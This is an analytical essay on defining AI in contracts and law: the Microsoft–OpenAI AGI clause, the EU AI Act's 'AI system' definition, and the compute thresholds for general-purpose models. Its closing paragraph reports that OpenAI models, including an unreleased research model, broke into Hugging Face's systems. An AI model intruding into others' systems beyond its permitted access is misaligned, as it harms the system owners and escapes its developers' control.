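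The body imposing a duty may also prefer to be vague. Earlier research had found that officials are less likely to implement vague court rulings than clear ones, which made it puzzling that judges wrote them. *The Value of Vagueness* (Staton and Vanberg, 2008) uses a game-theoretic model to explain why they do. Judges who are unsure how a policy will turn out can leave room for other policy makers. Judges who expect defiance can also hide it, because the public cannot easily tell when a government has disobeyed an unclear ruling. But a vague ruling puts much less pressure on the government to comply. The paper identifies conditions under which judges would accept this tradeoff but does not measure how often they do. A regulator dealing with a powerful AI company could face the same choice, because an order that the company openly ignored would expose the regulator's weakness.

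### The "AGI" clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For almost seven years, a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, made valuable rights depend on a term that was very hard to apply. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). It received commercial rights to OpenAI's technology, but would lose them if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The definition became public as evidence in Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

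OpenAI's board would decide when such a system existed, and the definition gave it wide discretion. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* points out that the economic value of many jobs is hard to define, and asks whether anyone could measure a system's performance before people used it in the real world.

According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, the clause was originally meant to stop a single profit-driven company from controlling a potentially world-changing technology. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, writes that some Microsoft executives thought it "arbitrary and unenforceable". Microsoft agreed anyway because it was so far behind in AI. Presumably, a clause these executives considered unenforceable was also easier to accept than a clear end date for Microsoft's rights.

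When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, the companies added a second test called "sufficient AGI". According to The Decoder, Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits investors were entitled to. Microsoft's maximum was then $92 billion. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report that put the total for the earliest investors at about $100 billion.

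Microsoft and OpenAI's profit test for AGI required judgement, even though it specified a sum of money. OpenAI's AI only had to be capable of earning the profits, so somebody would have had to forecast them. Microsoft's main protection was that it had to approve the forecasting method. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* argued that the test favoured Microsoft because OpenAI had never made a profit, but that would be right only if OpenAI had to earn the money first.

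By 2025 both companies were using the clause as leverage. OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure, which Microsoft withheld because it wanted the clause removed. Altman suggested that AGI was near. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed this as hype and argued that the real test would be 10 per cent annual growth in the world economy. OpenAI executives had reportedly discussed declaring AGI by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Each company favoured a threshold that suited it, since an early declaration would free OpenAI and a late one would preserve Microsoft's rights. One compromise under discussion was to replace AGI with artificial superintelligence, which would have set a later threshold.

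The companies announced a new agreement in October 2025. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration, according to Microsoft (2025). This took the final decision away from a party with an interest in the outcome, but it did not make the term clearer. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition was unchanged. The agreement also gave some of Microsoft's rights a fixed end date, so that less depended on the panel's decision. A further amendment in April 2026 did the same for most of Microsoft's other rights.

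| Right or payment | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

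OpenAI (2026) describes the payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the AGI clause is dead. The companies never settled what AGI meant. They replaced the term with end dates, much as the coffee exporters did with their quotas, and both companies can now plan around those dates. The public lost a safeguard, at least on paper, because Microsoft's licence no longer ends if OpenAI builds AGI, but part of the clause's original purpose survives because the licence is no longer exclusive.

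### Precise definitions that leave one's own products out

A company can also protect itself with a clear definition. If its largest planned training run will use 8 × 10^25 operations, a threshold of 10^26 would exempt it, but one of 5 × 10^25 would not. The company can argue for the higher threshold in the name of legal certainty. Competitors just above that threshold would bear the cost of compliance, and the public would bear any risk from the exempt model.

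The October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI set compute thresholds for any models Microsoft built if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before anyone had declared AGI. Microsoft described the thresholds as significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time. The limit it accepted therefore still allowed it to build models on that scale.

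People can detect a threshold chosen to exempt its sponsor more easily than deliberate vagueness, because they can compare the number with the products on either side of it. But they need to know how large those products are, and developers do not always publish that. A threshold that exempts its sponsor may also be a good one. Lawmakers could have chosen 10^26 simply because it is round and was above the models of the time.

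### Telling strategy from honest uncertainty

Many AI terms are unsettled even among people with nothing to gain. In 2025 the European Commission missed its target date for a code of practice on general-purpose AI, which led to speculation about industry lobbying. *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* (Khutsishvili, 2025) argues that the more fundamental problem was conceptual. Researchers had rarely used the term "general-purpose AI" before the Act defined it. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, has used it for a model that doesn't exist yet, one that could quickly learn to behave well in any task environment. Someone who says such a term is not ready for a fixed definition may simply be right. People rarely document their motives, so outsiders have to judge them by their conduct.

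A party that rejects every draft without offering one deserves more suspicion than a party that writes its own. Drafting takes work and exposes the drafter to criticism, which a party seeking delay would rather avoid. But a small delegation may have nobody who can draft, and a party that wants delay can propose a text it knows others will refuse. Nadella's growth test was clear and measurable, and he may have sincerely believed in it, but it would also have let Microsoft keep its rights for longer.

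Whether people accept a working definition can also help show why they oppose a fixed one. People who fear locking in a mistake should be less worried by a definition that expires and carries only light duties. If they still refuse, they may object to the rule itself, but they could also point out that provisional definitions can last, as the one in Executive Order 14110 did. Acceptance proves little if the working definition exempts the party accepting it.

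A party's motives are easier to judge from what it does after someone resolves its stated doubt. Suppose New York's task force had added a sentence excluding spreadsheet formulas. If the agency had then supported the definition, its concern was probably genuine. If it had immediately found another problem, it was more likely trying to delay. But an honest critic can have several objections, and doubts about AI can seldom be resolved so easily. OpenAI and Microsoft reached agreement without resolving theirs, once they had tied the money to dates. That suggests they disagreed mainly because of what would follow from declaring AGI, although both may have believed what they said about it.

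These tests can only change the odds. Suppose that half of all objectors are stalling, and that 70 per cent of those who are stalling refuse a working definition, compared with 20 per cent of honest objectors. The probability that somebody who refuses is stalling is then:

(0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.78

If the objector also offers no text, and 70 per cent of stallers but only 40 per cent of honest objectors do that, the probability that the objector is stalling rises to about 86 per cent. This assumes that refusing a working definition and offering no text are independent. A delegation with no lawyers might do both because it cannot assess or draft a definition, in which case the lack of text adds almost no evidence beyond the refusal.

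## How did the EU settle what counts as an AI system?

EU lawmakers rewrote the AI Act's definition of "AI system" several times between 2021 and 2024. The European Commission proposed the Act, then the Council, where national governments sit, and the European Parliament each drafted amendments before negotiating a final text. The Act mainly regulates particular uses, such as hiring and lending, and imposes no duties for most software that meets the definition. The definition therefore matters most when software has one of those regulated uses but may or may not be AI. A lender whose software falls outside the definition avoids the Act's duties for AI systems, regardless of how the software treats borrowers.

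### A list that covered almost any software

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 defined an AI system as software that was developed with at least one of the techniques listed in an annex and that could produce content, predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. The list had three entries: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems that reason from facts and rules supplied by specialists; and "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods". The Commission could update the list by delegated act, without a new legislative procedure, as long as it based the changes on characteristics similar to those of the techniques already listed.

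The phrase "statistical approaches" in the list's last entry could describe a great deal of ordinary software, which left the definition more open than a list normally would. *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), a collection of comments from 17 national governments, contains many objections to this entry. Austria thought the list would turn almost any modern software into AI. Belgium pointed out that randomised medical trials, which few people would call AI, use statistical approaches. Slovakia asked for one real example of an AI system that used only the techniques in the last entry. Portugal called the result "absurdly vague" and circular, because the annex named broad families of computing methods and relied on the words "artificial intelligence" in its own title to narrow them.

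Denmark wanted governments to agree on the definition before deciding on the rest of the proposal. It proposed wording that required a system to operate "with a level of autonomy". It also doubted that the Commission should be able to change such a basic term by delegated act. The EU treaties allow delegated acts to alter only the non-essential parts of a law, so Denmark asked the Council's lawyers whether the definition of AI counted as non-essential.

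### Who wanted a broad definition, and who a narrow one

Campaigners, companies and academics outside government disagreed about whether the technique behind a system mattered at all. Trincado Castán (2024) traces their arguments in *The legal concept of artificial intelligence*. Supporters of a broad definition thought people needed protection from automated decisions whatever software produced them. If a benefits office wrongly refuses a claim, the claimant suffers the same harm whether a programmer wrote the faulty rule by hand or the software learned it from data. Some academics suggested renaming the law a "Software Act".

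Companies such as Intel and IBM complained that the definition covered too much. Supporters of a narrower one argued that regulators should concentrate on the new problems machine learning creates, because even a system's developers may be unable to explain its outputs. They also worried about the cost of compliance, which estimates put at about 5,000 to 400,000 euros, although other researchers disputed those figures. Some also wanted to exclude expert systems, since people can inspect their rules. Critics replied that a plausible explanation can make users trust bad advice, and that if the definition listed only a few techniques, developers could avoid it by choosing another.

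The strength of each argument depends on the duty. A duty to check the quality of training data means little for a program that has none, which favours a narrow definition. But a duty to let a human oversee and correct decisions makes as much sense for handwritten rules as for learned ones, so it favours a broad one. A single definition had to cover both kinds of duty.

### From a list to a formula

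Slovenia, which chaired the Council's meetings in late 2021, tried to fix the list. Its compromise, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), required an AI system to work out how to achieve its objectives through "learning, reasoning or modelling". This requirement was meant to exclude traditional software. The Commission could still amend the list, but only within the limits of the main definition, and would have to review the list every 24 months.

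A year later the Council of the European Union dropped the annex and the Commission's power to amend it. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), which ministers adopted that December, limited the term "AI system" to systems using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The Commission could specify these techniques further through implementing acts, which are measures for applying a law uniformly. BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, praised the definition as "focused".

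The Council narrowed the definition less than this suggests. As Trincado Castán points out, the techniques in the deleted entry moved to new recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede an EU law's articles. These recitals listed logistic regression, Bayesian estimation and search methods as examples of machine learning. Another recital excluded systems that only execute rules written by people, which gave developers of conventional software a better argument that their products were not AI systems than they had under the original proposal.

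In June 2023 Parliament removed techniques from the definition. Its legal affairs committee had considered a draft opinion that recommended limiting the definition to machine learning and optimisation. Parliament instead chose wording close to that of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, so that the EU's definition would match international work on AI. To count as AI, a machine-based system had to have "varying levels of autonomy" and generate outputs that influenced its surroundings. Trincado Castán observes that autonomy was the only element that could separate AI from ordinary software, and that it is about as hard to define as intelligence.

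### The OECD changes its own definition

Parliament borrowed from the OECD's 2019 definition, which was about to change. The US Congress had copied the same definition into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020.

The OECD adopted a revised definition of an AI system on 8 November 2023. The revision added "content" to the outputs to make clear that the definition covered generative AI, although the OECD considers content technically a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision. It also added that a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and that systems differ in how far they adapt after release. It replaced "human-defined" objectives with "explicit or implicit" ones, because developers do not program all of a system's goals directly. ChatGPT, for example, acquired its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly from human feedback.

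One of the OECD's aims was to align its definition with the rules that the EU and Japan were drafting. Parliament's version had already included the phrase "explicit or implicit objectives" in June, so the OECD and the EU were adapting to each other. The OECD could act quickly because its definition is part of a non-binding recommendation, and its members updated the definition before they had finished a wider review of that recommendation. The EU was still negotiating, so it could use the new wording. The American statute kept the old wording, because a definition copied into a statute does not change automatically when the original is corrected.

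### What the final formula requires

Article 3(1) of the AI Act closely follows the revised OECD text. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". For explicit or implicit objectives, the system infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment.

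The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide this sentence into seven elements, but few of them exclude many systems. Recital 12, for example, explains autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". Under the Commission's reading, a system meets this test even if a person types in every input, provided that nobody controls or exactly specifies the output. Only systems that people operate manually throughout would fail it.

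Under the EU's definition, an AI system "may" be adaptive, meaning that it keeps learning while people use it. Because adaptiveness is optional, it doesn't exclude any system. A language model whose parameters stay the same after release can be an AI system, and so can a music recommender that learns from each listener.

Whether a system counts as AI therefore depends almost entirely on the word "infers". Recital 12 uses it for both the process of producing an output from an input, which happens while somebody uses the system, and the capability to derive a model or algorithm from data, which developers mostly use while building it. The recital names machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as techniques that make inference possible, so part of the old list remains as an explanation. It also excludes simpler traditional software and systems based on "rules defined solely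 by natural persons". This makes expert systems hard to classify, since people write their rules too. The usual distinction is that an expert system combines its rules to reach conclusions nobody entered, while simpler software only executes its rules, but many programs do some of each.

Because lawmakers dropped the list, the definition applies to new techniques as soon as they are invented, and developers cannot avoid the Act by choosing an unlisted method. The term "machine-based" is also broader than "software". The Commission thinks it can cover quantum computers and even biological systems that compute.

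But companies lost the chance to check their technique against a list, which would have been useful if the list had been shorter and more exact. The Commission lost the power to correct the definition with binding effect. Instead, the Act requires it to issue guidelines, which courts need not follow. Formally, this gave the governments that had resisted letting the Commission change the definition what they wanted. In practice, the Commission is still the first to interpret borderline cases, and Parliament and the Council cannot veto its guidelines as they could a delegated act.

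### The Commission's exclusions

The definition began to apply on 2 February 2025. Four days later the European Commission approved its guidelines in draft, and it formally adopted them in July. They leave out four groups of systems, on the grounds that some systems can infer only in a narrow way and have a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output:

- systems that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation, such as a model that helps a satellite network to allocate bandwidth;
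- basic data processing, such as database filters, ordinary spreadsheets and sales charts;
- classical heuristics, meaning practical problem-solving rules like those in a traditional chess program;
- simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

The exclusion of basic data processing is the easiest to justify, because such programs only carry out instructions that people wrote. The other exclusions fit the statute less well. Article 3(1) requires a system to infer, and the Commission accepts that the optimisation models can do this, but it excludes them anyway because they do not go beyond "basic data processing". Its examples include machine learning models that approximate the behaviour of clouds in weather forecasts, even though recital 12 names machine learning as a technique that enables inference. According to the guidelines, such models adjust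 themselves to compute more efficiently, rather than to change their decisions "in an intelligent way". This test has the same circularity Portugal had complained about, because readers must already know what counts as intelligent.

The guidelines also suggest that if a method has long been used, that is a sign it is only basic data processing. Age is a poor test, because the Commission's own examples of AI include early expert systems for medical diagnosis, and one of the best known of these, MYCIN, dates from 1972.

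In the Commission's defence, recital 12 calls for excluding simpler software, so there has to be some boundary. In 2021, Poland and Czechia asked to exclude regression, a standard statistical method for estimating how one quantity depends on others. But the Council's 2022 recitals classed logistic regression as machine learning, and the final recital 12 does not mention it. A court could find support in the drafting history for either including or excluding regression.

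### Four systems, three texts

How much the changes mattered can be seen by applying the main versions to particular systems.

| System | Commission proposal, 2021 | Council text, 2022 | Final Act and guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet formula for sales tax | Probably outside | Outside | Outside |
| Credit score from logistic regression | Covered | Covered, since a recital names the technique | Covered by the Act's wording, but the guidelines leave room for dispute |
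| Traditional chess program | Covered as a search method | Unclear | Excluded by the guidelines, unclear under the Act |
| AI agent that uses tools | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The spreadsheet is simple because a person wrote the formula and the computer only executes it. The credit score is harder. Suppose that a lender estimates the probability p that a borrower will default from the number of missed payments, m, and the borrower's debts as a share of annual income, d:

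z = −3 + 0.9m + 2d

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

For somebody with two missed payments and debts worth half a year's income, z is −0.2 and p is about 0.45. If a bank employee chose the numbers −3, 0.9 and 2 from experience, people defined all the rules and the formula is not AI. If a computer estimated the same numbers from past loans by logistic regression, the system learned from data and appears to meet Article 3(1). The applicant gets the same score either way and cannot tell which method the bank used. The Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so the bank's duties could depend entirely on whether a person or a computer set the three numbers. Supporters of a broad definition had this kind of result in mind.

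The guidelines mention logistic regression in a passage about systems that improve or accelerate established optimisation methods. A lender could quote that passage to argue that its credit score isn't covered, and add that banks have used such scores for decades. The better reading is that the score is covered, because the lender uses it to judge people rather than to speed up a calculation.

In its guidelines, the Commission excludes traditional chess programs because they do not need to learn from data. These programs use a method called minimax. They look several moves ahead, assume that the opponent will always reply as well as possible, and choose the move with the best guaranteed result, using a formula that people wrote to score each position. But elsewhere in the guidelines, the Commission accepts that AI need not learn from data and lists search among the logic-based techniques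 that count. This matters beyond chess because a school authority could use similar search methods to assign pupils to schools, which is a high-risk use. The Commission's reason would not exclude the many modern chess engines that score positions with a neural network.

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, usually by letting a language model decide when to search the web, run code or use other software. All three texts cover agents, because developers build the language model with machine learning and the model's decisions affect other systems. An agent might also use a spreadsheet or a chess program as a tool, which would not be an AI system by itself but could arguably become a component of one.

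### Does a scale of autonomy work for agents?

Lawmakers didn't have to amend the definition when AI agents arrived, partly because it treats autonomy as a matter of degree. The phrase "some degree" of independence works as a test of what the Act covers because it applies to a system that acts alone for a day as well as to a spam filter.

The definition does much less to distinguish one covered system from another. It attaches no consequence to greater autonomy, so the spam filter and the agent are equally AI systems. The European Commission tells providers to consider the level of autonomy when they design human oversight and other safeguards, but its guidelines contain no scale for measuring autonomy.

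A single scale of autonomy would be hard to construct. One agent might take 200 steps to research and plan a trip, then ask its user to approve the payment. Another might take two steps, finding a ticket and buying it without asking. The first is far more autonomous if measured by the number of steps, but only the second is free to spend somebody's money. A regulator worried about unauthorised purchases would want to know what each agent may do without approval, which the total amount of human involvement would not reveal. Delegates to the UN talks on autonomous weapons describe their subject more in this way, by whether a machine selects and engages targets without a person.

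Agents also make it harder to say where an AI system ends. One company may train the model, another may write the software that runs it in a loop, and a customer may connect it to a payment account. The Commission's guidelines don't help here because they leave out the difference between AI systems and general-purpose models. If the agent can spend money only because the customer connected the account, the provider may have assessed a much less autonomous system than the one in use.

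For particular duties, lawmakers could replace "varying levels of autonomy" with a fixed test, such as whether an agent can transfer money or delete records without prior approval. Companies could apply that test more easily, but they could also satisfy it by adding an approval button that users learn to press without reading. Regulators would still have to judge whether users had really approved the action.

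The European Commission could add AI agents to its guidelines without amending the Act, and it has said it will update the guidelines in light of practical experience and new uses. New examples would help companies plan, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of Article 3(1). This also applies to the exclusions the Commission has already announced.

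## How did general-purpose AI get its definition in EU law?

The AI Act mainly regulates what the European Commission's *AI Act* page calls "specific uses of AI", such as sorting job applications. This approach suits software built for one purpose, but not a large language model, which one customer may use to rank applicants and another to write birthday poems. The developer doesn't know how each customer will use the model, and customers can't see how the developer trained it.

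The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no category for general-purpose AI models, although OpenAI had released GPT-3, which could translate, summarise and answer questions, in 2020. The proposal tied most duties to a system's "intended purpose", so a developer that intended no particular purpose would have had few duties. A company that built a hiring tool on GPT-3 would have been responsible for the whole system, including the quality of training data it had never seen.

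### From no category to two tiers

Slovenia's compromise text of November 2021 made the gap explicit. Selling a general-purpose AI system would not by itself bring it under the Act, and whoever gave the system a regulated purpose would take on the duties.

The Council reversed this a year later, in a text that ministers adopted in December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The text defined a general-purpose AI system as one that its provider intended to perform generally applicable functions, such as speech recognition, translation or answering questions. If customers might put the system to a high-risk use, its provider would have to meet requirements based on those for high-risk systems. The Council left the details of these requirements open, and they would apply only after the Commission had adapted them in an implementing act, due within 18 months of the law's entry into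 force. A provider could also avoid them by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith.

Parliament wrote the duties itself, adopting rules in June 2023 for "foundation models", a term that researchers at Stanford University had coined two years earlier. It defined these as models trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks, test and document their models and register them in an EU database, regardless of how customers later used the models. Parliament made no distinction by size or ability, so a start-up with a modest model would have had the same core duties as the developer of GPT-4.

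By October 2023 the negotiators were discussing tiers, with extra duties only for the most capable models. In November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper against binding rules for foundation models of any size. They argued that the risks came from applications rather than from the technology. They proposed that developers instead publish model cards, which are short documents describing what a model can do and where it fails. This would happen under a code of conduct that carried no sanctions at first.

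Parliament's negotiators refused to leave the most capable models to self-regulation. The two sides reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. Developers of every general-purpose model would have some duties, mainly about documentation and copyright, and developers of the most capable models would have more. The codes that the three governments had preferred kept a smaller role, as developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) summarises the result as two sets of rules in one law, one regulating AI systems by the risks they pose and the other regulating general-purpose models by their capabilities.

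### What companies asked for

Developers of large models wanted the Act to keep regulating uses. In a paper given to EU officials in 2022, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system, although customers might use it in high-risk ways. Microsoft and Google had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on the companies that chose a high-risk use. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the Act, but he withdrew the remark within days.

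European companies objected too. In June 2023 more than 150 executives, including those of Siemens, Renault and Heineken, signed an open letter against Parliament's rules for foundation models. They warned that the rules would bring high compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks, and that innovative companies would move abroad. Mistral, a French developer founded that spring, argued that the Act was a product safety law and should stay one. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, compared foundation models to programming languages, which nobody regulates on the basis of the programs people might write in them.

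Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised Mistral, and critics saw the company's influence in the three governments' paper. The paper took the same position as Mistral, but a government that hoped for a national competitor to OpenAI could have reached that position with little persuasion.

The companies' argument works well for hiring, where the harm depends on what the employer does with the model. It works less well if a model helps somebody make a weapon, because there may be no company between the developer and that person to regulate. Their approach would also move costs from the developer to its customers, who are often smaller and know less about the model. But Parliament's single tier would have been expensive for small developers, and the final text addressed this by reserving its heaviest duties for a few models.

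### What the Act adopted

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other products. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. It depends on what the model can do, whereas the Council's 2022 text depended on what the provider intended.

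Lawmakers named the higher tier "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model belongs in this tier if it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

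This definition sets no fixed level of capability. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that the threshold is expected to rise as the best models improve. A model could therefore fall below the threshold in 2027 with abilities that would have put it well above the threshold in 2024. That suits a law about the most advanced models, but not dangers that stay the same when someone builds a more capable model, such as a model's ability to help a novice make a pathogen.

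Lawmakers added a number to make the standard easier to apply. Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The count includes the first large training run, later training and the generation of private synthetic data. It excludes the compute used to train any stronger "parent" model whose outputs the developer used to train the new one (a technique called distillation). The count can also be imprecise, because the Commission accepts estimates with a margin of error of 30 per cent. A developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 has met this standard even if the true total is 1.04 × 10^25.

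### Getting out of the higher tier, and being put into it

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It may therefore have to notify the Commission before training has finished, or even begun.

With the notification, the provider may try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The provider carries the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The European Commission asks for actual or forecast benchmark results and details such as the model's size, data and training methods. It will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider whose model is at 1.2 × 10^25 has a better chance than one whose model is at 10^26.

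The Commission treats a provider's safeguards as a way of meeting the duties, not as grounds for exemption from them. The duties still apply while the Commission considers a provider's argument for exemption. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it notifies the provider, but they can return if the facts change.

The Commission can also move a model up. It may designate one below 10^25 on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must have regard to the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces:

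- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or a substitute such as cost or energy use;
- the types of input and output;
- results on benchmarks, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, presumed to be high from 10,000 registered business users;
- the number of registered end users.

Annex XIII gives these criteria no weights. A widely used model with modest abilities could qualify, as could a very capable model with few users, and neither provider could work out in advance whether its model would. However, the extra duties begin only when the provider learns of the designation, and after six months it can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. The guidelines describe no similar reassessment for a model that was among the best when its provider notified the Commission but has since fallen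 behind.

### Turning "significant generality" into a number

The articles set no numerical threshold for the lower tier. A recital came closest, suggesting that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. Before issuing guidelines, the European Commission promised to clarify the term with help from its Joint Research Centre, which was studying the question. The Commission opened a public consultation on 22 April 2025 and published the guidelines on 18 July, 15 days before the duties began to apply.

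Under the guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if it was trained using more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language (as text or speech) or produce images or video from text. The Commission calls this an "indicative criterion", so it applies in ordinary cases but allows exceptions.

The consultation draft had proposed a threshold of 10^22. Under the formula C = 6ND, a model with a billion parameters reaches 10^22 with about 1.7 trillion tokens of training data, and 10^23 with about 17 trillion. The European Commission explains in a footnote that it made the change because several models on its earlier list of examples fell below 10^23, but academic groups and non-profit organisations had trained those only for research, so it judged them unrepresentative of the models that the Act should cover.

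This spares university researchers some paperwork and shows that the consultation was worth holding, but the reasoning is a little circular. The Commission set the boundary by looking at typical models, after removing those it thought should fall outside the boundary. It also chose which models to remove based on who had trained them and why, which has no bearing on how general a model is.

The requirement of language or image output is better justified. A model that handles language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission thinks no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. Images and video qualify because people can ask for almost any picture. A model for weather or chess fails the criterion even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP.

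A model that meets the criterion is still not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model that doesn't meet it is general-purpose if it can competently do many. The European Commission calls both situations exceptional, but six of the nine models it describes as outside the definition meet the criterion and are excluded only because their abilities are narrow. These six include an image upscaler and a music generator whose sung lyrics count as speech. The Commission gives no example of a model that falls below 10^23 and is still covered.

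The guidelines also settle who is responsible when one company modifies another's model. The modifier becomes the provider of a new model only if it has significantly changed the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission again gives a number for judging this, a third of the compute used to train the original.

| Question | Open test | Number that usually decides it |
|---|---|---|
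| Is the model general-purpose? | Significant generality and a wide range of tasks | More than 10^23 FLOP, with language, text-to-image or text-to-video output |
| Does it have systemic risk? | Capabilities that match the most advanced models | More than 10^25 FLOP |
| Has a modifier become a provider? | Significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk | More than a third of the original training compute |

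Only the 10^25 threshold is in the Act itself. The other two numbers are guidance.

### Three models

Suppose a company uses 10^24 FLOP to train a model that turns recorded speech into text. The model generates text, and its training compute is ten times the threshold, so it meets the indicative criterion. But the Commission uses this example and concludes that the model is not general-purpose, because it can do only one kind of task and Article 3(63) requires a wide range. If the company later trains the model to translate, summarise and answer questions about what it hears, that conclusion becomes steadily harder to defend, and there is no numerical threshold for how wide the range must be.

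**A small chatbot.** Now take a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens of training data:

C = 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

The chatbot generates text but was trained with less than 10^23 floating-point operations, so the criterion suggests that it is not general-purpose. The developer must then ask whether it is an exception. If it can competently write code, translate and explain a contract, Article 3(63) covers it regardless of its training compute. Small models can be surprisingly capable when they learn from larger ones, and for models in the lower tier the Commission counts only the compute that directly updates the model's own parameters, not the compute used to train the larger model.

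The figures for this chatbot come from the Commission's annex, which lists eight anonymous models to justify the compute threshold. The chatbot has 3.8 billion parameters, well above the one billion in the recital, but it falls below the compute threshold. Another model on the list meets the compute threshold, with 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, but has only 600 million parameters. A careful developer of the chatbot should probably assume that the Act covers it if it is good at many things. A developer that relied on the compute threshold instead would have a reasonable excuse the first time, but perhaps not after that.

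**A heavily fine-tuned open model.** Suppose that a company downloads a model with 70 billion parameters, which its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The original training took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and a third of that is 2.1 × 10^24. The company trains the model on another 6 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (6 × 10^12) ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 40 per cent of the original, so the company becomes the provider of the modified model. Its duties cover only the modification, including the new training data. If it releases the result free of charge under a genuinely open licence, it is exempt from most of the documentation duties but still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the data. If it had trained on 2 trillion extra tokens instead of 6 trillion, it would have used about 13 per cent and had no provider's duties.

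If the company doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the guidelines use the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model outside the higher tier, the limit then becomes a third of 10^23. The company would reach that limit, and take on legal duties, after about 79 billion tokens, whereas it could have used 5 trillion if the original developer had published its figures.

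The one-third rule may also leave a gap just below the higher tier. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a modifier adds 2 × 10^24, the total passes the 10^25 threshold. But the original developer stayed below the threshold, and the modifier added less than a third, which is too little to become a provider. Read literally, the guidelines require nobody to notify the Commission. The Commission could answer that the modification still changed the model significantly, since the one-third rule is only indicative. It expects few modifications to reach a third for now, and says it may revise the approach as they grow.

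### What was still open when enforcement began

The rules on models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, order a recall and impose fines. Its AI Office, which supervises model providers, sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. The office assumed that the providers it contacted had already checked whether their models were general-purpose or posed systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

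One large question was whether the Act covers a model that its developer uses only in-house. It had become urgent in July, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that, according to OpenAI's technical report, the model with the broadest confirmed role in the break-in was a research model that OpenAI had never released.

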